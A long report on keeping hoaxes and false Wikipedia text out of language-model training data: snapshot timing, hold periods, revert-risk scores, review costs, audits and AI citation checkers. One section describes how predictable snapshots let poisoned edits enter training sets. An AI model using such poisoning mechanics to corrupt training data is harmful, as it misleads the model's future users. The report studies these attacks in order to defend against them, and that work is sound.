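A fair test would need web pages proven to be fabricated, such as the blog posts about bixonimania. The builder should compare them with ordinary pages that first appeared in the same month, as Kumar and colleagues did, and put all pages from a given site in either the training set or the test set. Otherwise the program may just learn to recognise the site.

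Machine-written pages are another reason to distrust a page's appearance. Brooks, Eggert and Peskoff (2024), in *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia*, ran two detectors of machine-written text on 2,909 new English articles from August 2024. The 207 articles that at least one detector flagged had about a fifth as many outgoing links per word as new articles in general, and 0.67 footnotes per sentence compared with 0.97. Sparse links were therefore still a clue to machine writing at that time, though many of the flagged articles may have been accurate.

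A lack of links and headings is unlikely to remain a useful sign of fabrication, since a language model can add them as easily as it writes paragraphs. Counting references is no more reliable, because machine-written text can cite real sources that do not support its claims.

### Checking claims against other text

Language models can also check a page's claims. *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models* (Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues, 2025) describes CLAIRE, a program that looks for contradictions between articles. It takes a single fact, searches the rest of Wikipedia for passages that might contradict it, distinguishes between people and places that share a name, and gives the fact a score from 0 to 1. For example, the article on the architect Oscar Niemeyer said that Lúcio Costa was 29 in 1936, but Costa's own article gave a birth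 date in February 1902, which would have made him 34.

The program flagged 44 of 700 randomly chosen facts from a November 2024 snapshot, and people confirmed 23 of them as contradictions. The resulting estimate is that at least 3.3 percent of facts in the English Wikipedia contradict another fact there, with a 99 percent confidence interval of 1.6 to 5.0 percent. The true share may be higher because the program misses some contradictions. On a separate set of 955 facts, its AUC was 75 percent. The program works better as an assistant to editors, and eight experienced editors found 65 percent more contradictions per hour with it than with other tools of their choice.

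Most of these contradictions are probably honest mistakes. In the 955-fact set, 55 percent of the contradictions involved numbers, and in more than two fifths of those the numbers differed by one. If 3.3 percent of facts conflict with something and are spread evenly, a page with 30 facts has a 63 percent chance of containing at least one of them. A contradiction means that some page needs correcting, but is weak evidence that anybody made the subject up.

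A stronger model with access to outside sources can find more. Bayer (2025), in *AI finds errors in 90% of Wikipedia's best articles*, asked GPT-5 to find at least one error in each day's "featured" article, Wikipedia's highest quality rating, for 31 days from 5 October 2025. The model reported 56 errors, of which 38 were genuine, and found at least one genuine error in 28 of the 31 articles.

One of them was an apparent act of vandalism from 2020. Someone had changed the number of floors in a New York skyscraper to 70, although the article's introduction said 67, and the false number had survived for five years. The model compared the figure with the introduction and outside records.

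In one false alarm, the model flagged a sales figure in an article on the video game *Terraria* as unsupported by its source, which was about a different game. But the source mentioned *Terraria* in passing and gave the same number. A reviewer has to open the source before accepting a flag like that.

These checks depend on finding a second account of the same thing, and the subjects tested so far are more likely than most to have one. Featured articles cite plenty of outside sources. Semnani and colleagues drew their 955 facts from a list of 50,000 important articles and dropped any fact for which a search found nothing that might contradict it. For an invented village with only one page, a search would also find nothing, so the program would report no contradiction, just as it does for a well-documented fact.

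Comparison with a database has the same limit. Wei, Ehrhart and Troncy (2026), in *Detecting Knowledge Inconsistencies Across Text, Tables, and Knowledge Graphs*, took 2,870 questions with answers in Wikipedia's tables and text. They had language models write queries to look up the same answers in Wikidata, Wikipedia's companion database. The largest model's queries returned an answer to compare for only about half the questions. Sometimes the entry was missing from Wikidata, which had no publisher for the novel *Writers & Lovers*, for example. In other cases the query was faulty, and the team found no reliable way to tell the two problems apart automatically.

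Even when both sources gave an answer, the answers did not fully match in 61 percent of cases. Some of these mismatches were differences in detail, such as one source giving a film's year and the other its exact release date, and others came from queries that looked up the wrong thing, so the figure should not be read as the share of answers that were false.

Builders need to record three results for each claim: supported, contradicted, or nothing found. A program that counts "nothing found" as a pass will let hoaxes through, while one that counts it as a failure will reject many pages about real villages and minor composers. *LLMPEDIA* (2026), which audited 20,092 claims from encyclopedia articles that language models wrote from memory, similarly distinguishes claims with insufficient evidence from false ones.

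An article about an invented subject usually mentions real ones, such as the Panamanian lake in the "Mustelodon" article, and claims about those are the ones to check first. Some claims should also leave records. A knighthood appears in official lists, a television channel needs a licence, and zoologists publish the names of new species. If a reviewer can search the complete record, a missing name is real evidence against the page. A failed search is very weak evidence against a claim about a village custom or an unpublished song.

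## When to copy a source and what to hold back

When a program has nothing to compare a new Wikipedia page with, waiting before adding it to the corpus can still help keep out false text. The delay gives Wikipedia's editors time to find problems, so the builder doesn't need its own reviewers. How much this helps depends on the length of the delay and the kind of false text.

### Timing the snapshot

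*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) showed that when a site takes snapshots on a predictable schedule, they can permanently preserve bad edits that editors revert soon afterwards. The paper proposed two defences for Wikipedia.

One way to keep vandalism out of a copy of Wikipedia is to copy the articles in random order over a longer period, so that nobody can predict when an article will be copied. Editors of the English Wikipedia took 2.5 hours on average to revert vandalism. If copying takes 24 hours, a bad edit is live for about a tenth of that time, so about 89.5 percent of vandalized articles would be copied without the bad edit. The protection is weaker if someone keeps restoring the edit.

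The other option is to copy an article, wait, and then apply the corrections that trusted editors made in the meantime. If the builder accepted everyone's changes, a vandal could use the wait to delete good text. Lengthening the wait from five minutes to a day would raise the share of bad edits caught from 50 to 90 percent.

These percentages cover only edits that somebody eventually reverted, so they leave out bad edits that nobody noticed. Carlini and colleagues also warn that both defences are weaker for articles with little activity and for languages with few moderators.

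Wikimedia researchers acknowledged the problem before the paper came out. English snapshots then began on the 1st and 20th of each month. According to Wikimedia Phabricator, the foundation's public task tracker, the mid-month run stopped in January 2026. *Wikimedia Downloads* now marks the old XML files as deprecated and offers new exports. A monthly schedule is still predictable, and the new exports may not include either defence. But anyone can apply the second one by setting a snapshot aside and later undoing the edits that Wikipedia's editors have reverted.

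### Holding back new pages

The simplest admission rule for whole pages is a hold period, which leaves out any page younger than a set age. According to figures from Kumar and colleagues, a one-day hold keeps out 92 percent of the hoaxes that editors eventually catch, and a one-month hold keeps out 96 percent.

Most of the hoaxes in a snapshot are old, however, so a hold removes a much smaller share of those. A hoax that lasts L days gets past a hold of T days only if L is greater than T, and it is then exposed to copying for L − T days. If people create N hoaxes a day, the average snapshot contains

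N × the average of max(0, L − T)

hoaxes that are old enough to enter the corpus. The table applies this to the earlier example of 1,000 hoaxes a year, with the same assumed lifetimes. It treats every hoax in a range as lasting the average for that range, which slightly flatters the longer holds. The last column uses the very rough figure of 500 new articles a day.

| Hold period | Caught hoaxes it stops | Hoaxes left in an average snapshot | New pages left out |
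|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 63.8 | 0 |
| 1 day | 92% | 63.5 | 500 |
| 30 days | 96% | 59.2 | 15,000 |
| 90 days | 96–99% | 52.6 | 45,000 |
| 1 year | about 99% | 40.0 | 180,000 |

A one-day hold removes about half a percent of the hoaxes in the snapshot, and a 30-day hold removes about 7 percent. The table doesn't count hoaxes that nobody ever finds, which would pass any of these holds.

A short hold is still worthwhile, because the table is based on the assumption that people don't time hoaxes around snapshots. Someone who posts a batch of pages just before a snapshot can get many short-lived hoaxes into it. A one-day hold would stop most of them, with almost no downside.

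*Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning* gives this idea a formal version. *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning* (2023) measures an attack by when its data arrived, because an attacker can cheaply add more samples but can't backdate them. Earliness is how long before the end of data collection the first bad data appeared. A training method f is robust up to an earliness of τ if

f((D_clean \ D_remove) ∪ D_insert, x₀) = y₀

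for every set of removed and inserted data within that limit. In other words, the trained model still gives the answer y₀ to the question x₀. Such a guarantee is useful against a last-minute attack but not against an old hoax. Jacob Isaacson's biography was more than 14 years old in March 2023, and a builder who distrusted everything newer than that would have little corpus left.

The hold should start when a patroller reviews the page, because that is when Kumar and colleagues started counting. When the review queue is about four weeks long, as it was in July 2025, a 30-day hold that starts when the page is created could end only days after anyone first looks at it.

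Wikimedia Enterprise's *More Data with every Article Revision and Probability of Revert*, from the foundation's commercial data service, explains that search engines don't index a new Wikipedia article until a patroller has reviewed it or it is 90 days old. The service passes this "noindex" mark on to its customers, who can use it to leave out the same pages. Leaving out marked pages won't exclude a hoax that a patroller has approved or one that has gone unreviewed for 90 days.

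### Applying later deletions to an old copy

Holding back new pages removes far more real pages than hoaxes. A builder can instead copy everything, wait, and then remove the pages that editors have since deleted as hoaxes. If hoaxes appear at a steady rate, both methods remove the same number of hoaxes for the same wait, because a snapshot contains as many hoaxes that are already more than a year old as hoaxes that will last more than another year. Checking one year later would therefore also leave 40 of the 64 hoaxes, but it would keep all the new real pages.

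Waiting often adds no delay, because builders use old snapshots anyway. Olmo 3 came out about two and a half years after its Wikipedia snapshot. On the same assumptions, removing the hoaxes deleted in those years would have left about 25 of the 64. Isaacson's biography, exposed only in 2026, would have remained. For a builder who already has an old snapshot, this looks like the method in this section with the most benefit for the effort.

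Wikimedia Enterprise's *Data Model and Data Dictionary* lists deletions among the events in its feed of changes. But a deleted page isn't necessarily false, because editors also delete pages about real subjects that they consider too minor. A builder who removed every deleted page would lose text on thinly covered subjects, so a person or program has to check the stated reason for each deletion.

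Cleaning software may strip the hoax warning from pages still under discussion on the day of the snapshot but keep the false text, so a builder should also look for the warning templates in the raw snapshot and drop the pages that have them. Based on the earlier counts, this would remove about one real page for every 22 hoaxes.

Copies of the page on other websites are harder to deal with. In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) collected monthly versions of about 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia articles from 2016 to 2023 and searched open training sets for close matches. One set, RedPajama, included a Wikipedia snapshot from March 2023, yet over 80 percent of the matching documents were versions from before 2023. Another, RefinedWeb, excluded wikipedia.org but still contained Wikipedia text from other sites. Deduplication had missed some copies that differed only in spacing or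 citation numbers.

A builder who picks a clean revision may still train the model mostly on older ones, because outdated versions remain in circulation. Obscure articles change less often and probably have fewer outdated versions in circulation, but every version of a hoax article is false.

A builder can find the copies by taking the text of each deleted hoax from an older snapshot and searching the whole corpus for close matches, as Cheng and colleagues did with real articles. This will miss reworded copies. Removing every page that contains the hoax's name would catch more of them, but it would also remove the articles that expose the hoax, which may be the only text in the corpus that corrects it.

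Repeating a recent copy of a source can help a model learn sentences that editors have since corrected. The Pile included its March 2020 Wikipedia snapshot three times, and models trained on it predicted the March 2020 versions of articles best. Models trained on the deduplicated Pile, which lacked the extra copies, best predicted versions from an earlier date. Repeating a checked copy seems to outweigh some of the outdated ones.

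### Choosing a revision

When a real article contains false statements, the page still belongs in the corpus, but the curator has to choose which revision to take. One rule is to take the newest revision that stood unchanged for a set time, such as a week. This discards the most new material on busy articles, where Wikipedia's own checking is strongest, because finding a quiet week could mean going back months. It also gives the least protection on neglected articles, where checking is weakest, because almost every revision qualifies when nobody is editing.

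According to Wikimedia Enterprise, trust in an edit grows only after several further revisions. A builder could therefore accept a sentence only after, say, three other people have edited the same paragraph and left the sentence in place. That would be better evidence than the sentence's age, but it would exclude most text on little-read subjects.

Wikimedia also offers an estimate of how likely editors are to revert each edit. *Fair multilingual vandalism detection system for Wikipedia* (Trokhymovych, Aslam and colleagues, 2023) describes such a model for 47 languages, trained on six months of edits and tested on the following week. It had an AUC of 88 percent, against 84 percent for the older system. At a threshold that caught three quarters of the reverted edits, editors had reverted 28 percent of the edits it flagged.

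Editors reverted about 7 percent of the edits in the test. At that rate, out of 10,000 edits, the model would catch roughly 525 of the 700 bad ones and hold back about 1,350 good ones. Losing those good edits is acceptable because a builder who rejects an edit can use the previous revision and misses only the update.

But the score doesn't help catch hoax articles. Trokhymovych and colleagues excluded edits that create a page, and according to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Provide AbuseFilter condition for revertrisk threshold*, the version now in use doesn't handle page creation either. The model also learned from what editors had reverted, so it may miss the same things they did. Its most influential feature was whether the editor had an account, and a hoaxer like Zhemao, with a long record and an award, would look safe by that measure.

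MediaWiki's *Extension:ORES/AbuseFilter variables* gives a 15 percent "false positive rate" for the "high" threshold of a related model, and explains this as the share of flags that are wrong. The term normally means the share of good edits that are flagged. In the example above, the model flags about 15 percent of good edits, but 72 percent of its flags are wrong. A builder should find out which share a figure measures before choosing a threshold.

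Coverage is uneven as well. Wikimedia Phabricator records thresholds for only 20 wikis, so builders would have to set their own for most languages.

### Giving unreviewed pages less weight

A builder can train on doubtful pages fewer times instead of leaving them out. If reviewed Wikipedia pages get six passes, as in the Common Pile, unreviewed ones could get one. This loses less coverage than holding them back, because every page stays in the corpus.

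The benefit of a lower weight depends on what else the corpus contains. For the rare eye disease in the earlier exposure table, it would cut a false page's share of the text on the disease from 60 to 20 percent, but for an invented subject with no other documents, the share would stay at 100 percent. The model would still train on the page less often, which may help, given the evidence that the number of false documents matters more than their proportion.

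The weights could also be based on scores other than review status. Wikimedia Enterprise supplies one score for how much a page needs more citations and another for the quality of its existing references. Using the first would give low weight to many accurate pages by inexperienced writers. It would also miss some hoaxes, since Zhemao's articles had plenty of references. Wikimedia Enterprise's *What are Credibility Signals* cautions that the signals are not judgements about accuracy or truth.

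### Approval before publication

Some Wikipedia editions hold edits back from readers. In 2008, the German Wikipedia adopted Flagged Revisions, a system that queues edits by new users and people without accounts. Readers see the last approved version until a trusted volunteer accepts or rejects the change.

Tran, Champion and colleagues (2022), in *The Risks, Benefits, and Consequences of Prepublication Moderation*, studied 17 language editions in the year before and the year after each one turned the system on. They fitted a trend to each period and measured the jump between the two trends. The table gives the jumps in standard deviations of each edition's monthly figures, so that large and small editions count equally.

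| Monthly figure | Users without accounts | First-time registered users | All editors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected edits that readers could see | −1.78 | −1.76 | −1.27 |
| All rejected edits | −0.54 | 0.02 | −0.40 |
| Share of edits rejected | −0.08 | 0.10 | −0.33 |
| All edits | −0.63 | 0.00 | −0.32 |

The system hid bad edits very effectively, and every result in the first row is statistically significant. There is no clear sign that people submitted better edits because they knew someone would review them. Users without accounts probably edited less. The paper says this drop is not significant after correcting for multiple tests, but the p-value in its table, 0.003, is below the corrected threshold of 0.00625.

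The effect on newcomers was small. Before the change, an estimated 67 percent of newcomers who registered but did not get their first edits published edited again within 60 days. The system reduced that figure by about 2 percent. The study could easily have missed modest effects on the monthly figures, since it had an 80 percent chance of detecting a jump of 0.4 standard deviations.

For a corpus builder, the study's main weakness is that it counts an edit as bad only if editors rejected it, so a plausible falsehood that a reviewer approved would count as a good edit. More encouragingly, when an edition switched the system on, the software also queued older edits by untrusted users for review, and rejections of edits by people without accounts rose sharply that month. Rechecking old text apparently found problems that ordinary checking had missed, although reviewers may also have been unusually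 strict at the start.

Despite these results, the system stopped spreading. Tran, Take and colleagues (2024) studied 175 documents and seven interviews for *Challenges in restructuring community-based moderation* and found that this was because the system conflicted with the communities' norms and was costly to maintain. German editors had voted to keep it by 905 to 362, but the Wikimedia Foundation halted new installations in 2017. In editions that still use it, a builder can take the last approved revision, which Wikimedia Enterprise marks in its data.

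A builder could also run an approval queue for the corpus alone. This would avoid the main objection to Flagged Revisions, because contributors would still see their edits on the site immediately and would have no new reason to leave. The queue would still need reviewers. At the time of the 2022 study, the German Wikipedia had 19,994 people with review rights, and the median wait for edits by users without accounts was less than two hours. The Russian Wikipedia had 2,422 reviewers, and the median wait was more than 13 days.

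## What expert review costs and how to ration it

An approval queue needs reviewers, whose time costs money even when they volunteer. To budget for them, a builder needs to know how long it takes to check an article properly. The best recent figure comes from Wiki Education, a small American nonprofit that helps university students and academics write for Wikipedia.

### A month of checking

In 2025, Wiki Education ran 3,078 new articles by its participants through Pangram, a program that detects machine-written text. Pangram flagged 178 of them. According to Wiki Education's *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing*, about half the staff then spent a month that summer reviewing the flagged articles.

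Only 7 percent of the articles had invented sources, fewer than the staff had expected. More than two thirds failed verification because they cited real sources that did not contain the claims. A program that only checked whether each source existed would have caught about 12 of the 178 articles and missed more than 100 others that failed verification. When the staff proposed deleting some of the worst articles, other editors removed several of the proposals, as someone had done for "Mustelodon" in 2008.

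Wiki Education gives no comparable figure for articles that Pangram did not flag, and failed verification is common in ordinary articles too. Walden, Ricci and colleagues (2026) found in *How Grounded is Wikipedia?* that about 30 percent of the claims they annotated in the main text of Wikipedia biographies had no support in the publicly accessible sources cited for them. At that rate, an article with ten cited claims has a 97 percent chance of at least one failure. In most of the flagged articles, nearly every cited sentence failed, which is a better sign that something was wrong with them.

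Wiki Education lists 12 staff members. If six of them worked full-time on the review for a month, at 160 hours each, it took 960 hours, or 5.4 hours per article. If they spent half their time on it, it took 2.7 hours per article. Wiki Education's *2025–26 Annual Plan* (2025) budgeted $577,000 for July to September 2025, so half of one month's budget was about $96,000. If the six worked full-time, that is roughly $540 per article, or $100 per hour of review, including overheads.

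Since then, Wiki Education has shifted much of the work to the people who add the text. Staff remove flagged text from live articles, and it may return only if the contributor can quote the passage that supports each claim. Wiki Education's mid-year update, *Generative AI and Wikipedia* (2026), reports that the share of student work flagged by Pangram had fallen to just above 10 percent from a peak in spring 2025. Some of the decline could come from students disguising machine-written text better, and Wiki Education has no good way to measure what Pangram misses.

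A corpus builder who commissions or licenses text could make the same demand of the people who write it. This won't work for a web crawl, because the builder has no contact with the authors and no leverage over them.

### The cost of checking everything

A trillion tokens is about 750 billion words. At 250 words a minute, reading them once takes 50 million hours. At $50 an hour, that costs $2.5 billion, not including time spent looking anything up.

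English Wikipedia is far smaller, with about 7.27 million articles and roughly 5 billion words. The table compares the costs of reading and verifying it.

| Task | Hours | Cost at $50 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Read the Olmo 3 mixture once (5.93 trillion tokens) | 297 million | $14.8 billion |
| Read one trillion tokens once | 50 million | $2.5 billion |
| Read the English Wikipedia once | 333,000 | $17 million |
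| Spend an hour verifying each Wikipedia article | 7.3 million | $364 million |
| Spend 5.4 hours verifying each Wikipedia article | 39 million | $2 billion |

Paying people to read Wikipedia would be cheap by the standards of a large AI company, but they would find little. A reader who looks nothing up will catch only contradictions and errors about things they already know. Spending an hour verifying each article would cost about 22 times as much as reading alone.

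Most of that cost comes from reviewing existing articles. Wikipedia adds roughly 500 new articles a day, and spending an hour checking each would take 182,500 hours a year, or about 91 full-time reviewers, and cost $9.1 million. A large developer could afford to give every new Wikipedia article at least a brief check and work through the older ones in order of priority.

The hourly rate varies widely with who does the work. Mercor, a company that recruits professionals to produce and grade training data, said in October 2025 that it paid them more than $85 an hour on average, which would raise every cost in the table by 70 percent. 404 Media's *AI translations are adding hallucinations to Wikipedia articles* describes a job advertisement from OKA, which pays people to translate Wikipedia articles. The advertisement offered $397 a month for up to 40 hours a week, or about $2.30 an hour for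 someone working full hours. Specialists in medicine or law would cost more than either.

Academic journals get most of this labour free. Aczel, Szaszi and Holcombe (2021), in *A billion-dollar donation*, estimated that researchers spent more than 100 million hours on peer review in 2020, and that US reviewers' time alone was worth over $1.5 billion. Reading one trillion tokens would take about half as many hours as that reviewing. Surveys usually find that a typical review takes about five hours, close to the Wiki Education figure, although referees mostly judge methods and arguments and seldom open every reference.

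### Encyclopedias that started with experts

Several encyclopedias have tried to get expert approval for every article, or at least for a trusted core.

| Project | Process | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nupedia (2000–2003) | Seven steps, overseen by editors who normally had doctorates | 24 approved articles, with about 150 more in progress |
| Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (from 1995) | A specialist writes and maintains each entry, and other specialists review it | 1,774 entries by August 2022 |
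| Scholarpedia (from 2006) | Invited or approved experts write, and anonymous reviewers must be satisfied before publication | 1,816 articles by December 2022 |
| Citizendium (from 2006) | Registered members write, and expert editors may approve the result | About 17,000 articles, of which roughly 160 were approved |

At Nupedia, an article went through assignment, the search for a lead reviewer, the lead review, an open review, two rounds of copyediting and final approval. Eight months after its launch, Nupedia had published only two full-length articles. Wikipedia began in January 2001 as a side project to supply articles for this process and had 18,000 articles within a year.

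Nupedia's owner, the internet company Bomis, stopped paying for an editor-in-chief in December 2001, and only two articles completed the review process after that year. Volunteer reviewers may need a paid organizer, although Wikipedia was also drawing people away by then.

The two successful projects averaged about 66 entries a year at Stanford and 108 at Scholarpedia. Together they produced roughly 3,600 articles, which is about what the English Wikipedia adds in a week. Citizendium's members had no trouble writing articles, but its experts approved only about 1 percent of them, so a builder can't assume that approval will keep pace with writing.

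Checking existing articles can go faster if the reviewers choose easy ones. Veropedia, a now-defunct commercial site that Wikipedia editors launched in October 2007, published stable copies of Wikipedia articles that met its standards. Its contributors checked and imported more than 5,800 in the first year, over fifty times Scholarpedia's average pace. However, they were not necessarily specialists, and they picked articles that were already good or easy to repair.

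Wiki Education's accounts give some idea of what it costs to involve unpaid experts. In 2024–25 it raised about $1.14 million for a program in which 299 scholars and other professionals edited around 1,000 articles, or roughly $1,100 per article. It raised $1.48 million for its student program, which covered 11,800 articles, or about $125 each. These costs are rough because grants can pay for work in later years, but the ninefold difference still suggests that experts cost much more to recruit and support than students.

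### Random audits

If experts can read only a tiny fraction of a corpus, a random sample will at least tell the builder how common errors are. Suppose a proportion p of pages contain a serious error. The chance that n randomly chosen pages contain none is

(1 − p)^n

Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives approximately 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If reviewers find no errors in 300 pages, the builder can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that the error rate is below 1 percent. The bound is the same whether the corpus has a hundred thousand pages or a hundred million.

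An audit that finds a few errors is still useful. The table gives the corresponding upper limits.

| Errors found | Upper limit | With 300 pages | With 3,000 pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 1.0% | 0.10% |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 1.6% | 0.16% |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 2.1% | 0.21% |
| 5 | 10.5/n | 3.5% | 0.35% |

At 5.4 hours a page and $50 an hour, auditing 300 pages costs $81,000 and auditing 3,000 costs $810,000. Many builders can afford that, but a single sample of the whole corpus reveals little about its weakest parts. If a tenth of the pages are on little-read subjects, a sample of 300 will include about 30 of them, and finding no errors in those 30 shows only that the error rate for such pages is below 10 percent. Builders should draw a separate sample from each area they worry about.

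Audits are also a poor way to find hoaxes. At the earlier rough estimate of one hoax of a known type per 35,000 Wikipedia articles, an audit of 3,000 pages has only about an 8 percent chance of including one. Audits are useful for measuring common problems, such as failed verification and wrong dates.

The formula assumes that reviewers catch every error. If they catch only half, a clean sample of 300 pages puts the limit at 2 percent instead of 1. The builder can estimate the miss rate by planting known errors in the reviewers' copies, much as Magnus did on the live site, and counting how many they report. The planted errors should be about as subtle as the real ones, and the builder must remove them afterwards.

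In their audit of 700 Wikipedia facts, Semnani and colleagues had people judge only the 44 that their program flagged. If reviewers had also checked 60 of the other 656 at random and found no contradictions, up to 5 percent of the unflagged facts, or about 33, could still have been contradictory. That is more than the 23 contradictions the audit confirmed. An audit that uses a program to choose what people read should therefore also have them check a fair number of unflagged items.

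The same study reports that contradictions are more common in history (17.7 percent) than in mathematics (5.6 percent). All the category rates it gives are well above the overall estimate of 3.3 percent, so they probably measure something different. They may still help a builder decide which subjects need larger samples.

### Getting more from each hour

The exposure ranking gives a starting order for finding and removing false pages, but it doesn't account for how long each check takes. In the earlier example, the page on a rare eye disease scored 1.62 and the one on a vanished village scored 0.50. If a specialist needs five hours to check the disease page and a generalist can look up the village in old maps in half an hour, the village page scores 1.0 points per hour and the disease page only 0.32, so the village page should be checked first. Dividing by cost instead of hours would favour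 the village page even more, since the generalist is probably cheaper per hour.

Reviewers can also stop early on a bad page. In most of the articles that Pangram flagged, nearly every cited sentence failed, so checking a few claims should be enough to recognise one. Suppose that 90 percent of the claims fail in a bad article and 30 percent fail in an ordinary one, as in the biographies. A reviewer checks five cited claims at random and rejects the article if at least four fail. If the claims fail independently, the reviewer will reject 92 percent of bad articles and only 3 percent of ordinary ones.

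Checking five claims at ten minutes each takes 50 minutes, compared with 5.4 hours for a full review. This check will not catch an isolated hoax in an otherwise sound article, so medical pages and others where one false sentence could do serious harm still need a full review.

### Reviewing sources and authors

Reviewers can accept or reject thousands of pages with one decision about their source. Wikipedia's editors took this approach with OKA's translators after finding that machine translation had introduced false statements. According to 404 Media, a translator who receives four correct warnings for failed verification within six months is blocked if editors find another failure. Editors may then delete the translator's other work without checking all of it, unless an established editor takes responsibility for it.

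A corpus builder could do the same with prolific authors of little-read pages. If half of an author's articles contain inventions, a random sample of five has a 97 percent chance of including at least one that does. Someone who could read Russian might have exposed Zhemao this way after a day or two of work, instead of after ten years. Excluding the rest of a suspect author's pages is also less drastic for a corpus builder than for Wikipedia, because the pages remain on the site and the builder can restore them to the corpus later.

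For other websites, the builder can sample pages from each site and apply the 3/n rule. If 60 sampled pages contain no errors, the rule gives an upper bound of 5 percent on the site's error rate. At an hour a page, sampling the thousand largest sites this way would take 60,000 hours and cost $3 million.

This approach is weakest for small sites, which supply much of the text on obscure subjects and may have fewer than 60 pages. A site with a good average can also have bad pages. Builders should sample a site again when it changes owners or suddenly starts publishing much more.

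### AI as the first reader

A language model can check thousands of references and pass the doubtful ones to a person. *AI Source Verification*, by the Wikipedia editor Alaexis, describes a tool that fetches a cited source and judges whether it supports the claim. The tool detects about 70 percent of unsupported claims and wrongly flags fewer than 15 percent of supported ones. In Alaexis's testing, roughly one in every 20 to 50 references had a real problem.

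Suppose the tool checks 1,000 references, 50 of which are bad. It will flag 35 of the bad ones and up to about 142 good ones, so a fifth of its flags will be correct. Someone checking references without the tool would find a problem in only one of every 20. With the tool, each hour of human checking therefore finds about four times as many bad references, though 15 of the 50 are missed. If 30 percent of the references were bad, as among the biography claims, two thirds of the flags would be correct, but the gain would be only about twofold.

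The two rates of bad references are so far apart partly because Alaexis counted genuine accuracy problems, whereas Walden and colleagues counted unsupported claims, many of which may be true. A builder has to choose one of these standards before setting a budget, because the standard determines how many flags reviewers will have to read.

Many claims have only partial support from their sources. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Exploration of automated verifiability checks* describes a Wikimedia Foundation test on citations that editors added in December 2025. In the first 51 cases, all from people with fewer than ten edits, the source fully supported about 30 percent of the claims, partly supported 25 percent and did not support another 25 percent. The rest had foreign-language or inaccessible sources. The first 50 claims averaged 4.5 separate statements each. One sentence about the band Soundgarden,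 for example, gave its record label, the year it signed, the label's size and the band's place among the first grunge bands to get such a deal. An editor would accept the sentence even if the source omits the year, but a strict program may flag it.

Models are better at detecting that a claim needs attention than at identifying what is wrong with it. *GANDR* (2026) tested an AI checker of legal claims against two people with legal training, who labelled 148 claims without seeing its verdicts. About 80 percent of the claims the checker flagged needed attention, and it flagged 87.5 percent of all the claims that needed it. But when it had to classify claims as supported, partly supported, unsupported or wrongly cited, it matched the human label only 46 percent of the time. A builder should use such a checker to decide what an expert reads next and ignore its more detailed verdicts.

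The program's errors may also lean toward accepting too much. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), researchers agreed with an AI evaluator on 69 percent of judgements about whether sources fully supported a claim. In 85 percent of the disagreements, or about a quarter of all judgements, the AI had accepted a claim that the researcher rejected. Agreement rose to 75 percent when the team left out one system whose claims the researchers found confusing, so some of the disagreement came from unclear writing. Even so, experts should see a sample of what the program accepts as well as everything it flags.

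For audits, individual mistakes matter less if they cancel out. *LLMPEDIA* compared an AI judge with human experts on 99 claims, which the judge had divided equally into 33 supported, 33 refuted and 33 with insufficient evidence. The experts classified 37 as supported, 24 as refuted and 38 as having insufficient evidence. The judge's count was therefore close for supported claims but much too high for refuted ones, which a builder most wants to measure. The experts could see the judge's verdicts, which may have made them more likely to agree.

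Models need outside records to check whether a reference exists. *GhostCite* (2026) gave 13 models access to web search and asked them to classify 100 references, half of which were invalid. The models averaged 38 percent accuracy, worse than guessing. Only one exceeded 50 percent, and it rejected nearly everything, including 88 percent of the valid references. Newer models may do better, but the method in *CiteCheck* (2026) looks safer. Its software retrieves the publication's record, and the model then scores how well the reference matches it. The builder can change the rejection threshold later without rerunning the model.

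The choice of model seems to matter less than the design of the check. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) compared eight models on 624 pairs of claims and sources and found no statistically clear difference in how well they judged factual support. A council of six other AI judges supplied the labels, so this partly measures agreement between models. But Wikimedia Phabricator's *Identify cases where reference does not support published claim* reports that Alaexis reached a similar conclusion from a much smaller test, in which open models were only slightly behind the best commercial one. A cheap model can check many more references for the same money.

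People still have to spend time on each flag. Bayer, who had made more than 50,000 Wikipedia edits, often needed a lot of time to learn enough about a subject to judge the errors GPT-5 reported. Some false alarms came from the way the software read the page. For example, it flagged a price field as empty when the field displayed normally for readers. In another case, the model correctly identified a badly worded sentence about a British coin, but the source it cited for its correction did not support the new wording. An expert should therefore approve both the finding of an error and any change to the text.

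The productivity gain in the study by Semnani and colleagues may also be smaller on ordinary pages. The eight editors worked on articles that the team already knew contained several contradictions, so there was always something to find. Seven of the eight said the program made them more confident, but that doesn't show they were more accurate. A builder could test for overreliance by hiding the program's verdict from reviewers in some cases and comparing their decisions with and without it.

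The largest gap in automated citation checking is sources that a program cannot open. In the Wikimedia Foundation test, a model could not judge almost half of the citations for this reason. Some had no web address, often because they cited books, and about a quarter of the websites blocked the program. Other sites had the text behind a paywall or in a part of the page that the software could not read. Builders should count these citations as unchecked and send the most exposed ones to people with library access.

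## What reviewers do not cover

A dataset builder can send a doubtful page to an expert only if a suitable one exists. For a page in Greenlandic, or about the farms of a single valley, there may be nobody other than its author who can read it and knows the subject. Few people can spot and report errors in such pages, so a lack of complaints doesn't show that they are accurate.

### Scots and Greenlandic

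The Scots edition of Wikipedia opened in June 2005. In August 2020, a Reddit user pointed out that an American teenager who did not speak Scots had written more than 20,000 of its articles, roughly a third of the total. The teenager had started at age twelve and had become one of the site's administrators. They had mostly taken English sentences and swapped in words from a Scots dictionary.

About 1.5 million people in Scotland said in the 2011 census that they could speak Scots, but few of them edited the site, and the problem took about seven years to become widely known.

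Most of the Scots Wikipedia articles were about real subjects but written in invented Scots, so a reviewer who checked only the facts would have passed many of them. The invented language could also affect which other pages enter a corpus. *How Good is Your Wikipedia?* (Tatariya, Kulmizev and colleagues, 2024) reports that most programs that can identify all of Wikipedia's languages were trained on Wikipedia itself. A program trained on the Scots edition might accept more invented Scots from the web and reject real Scots.

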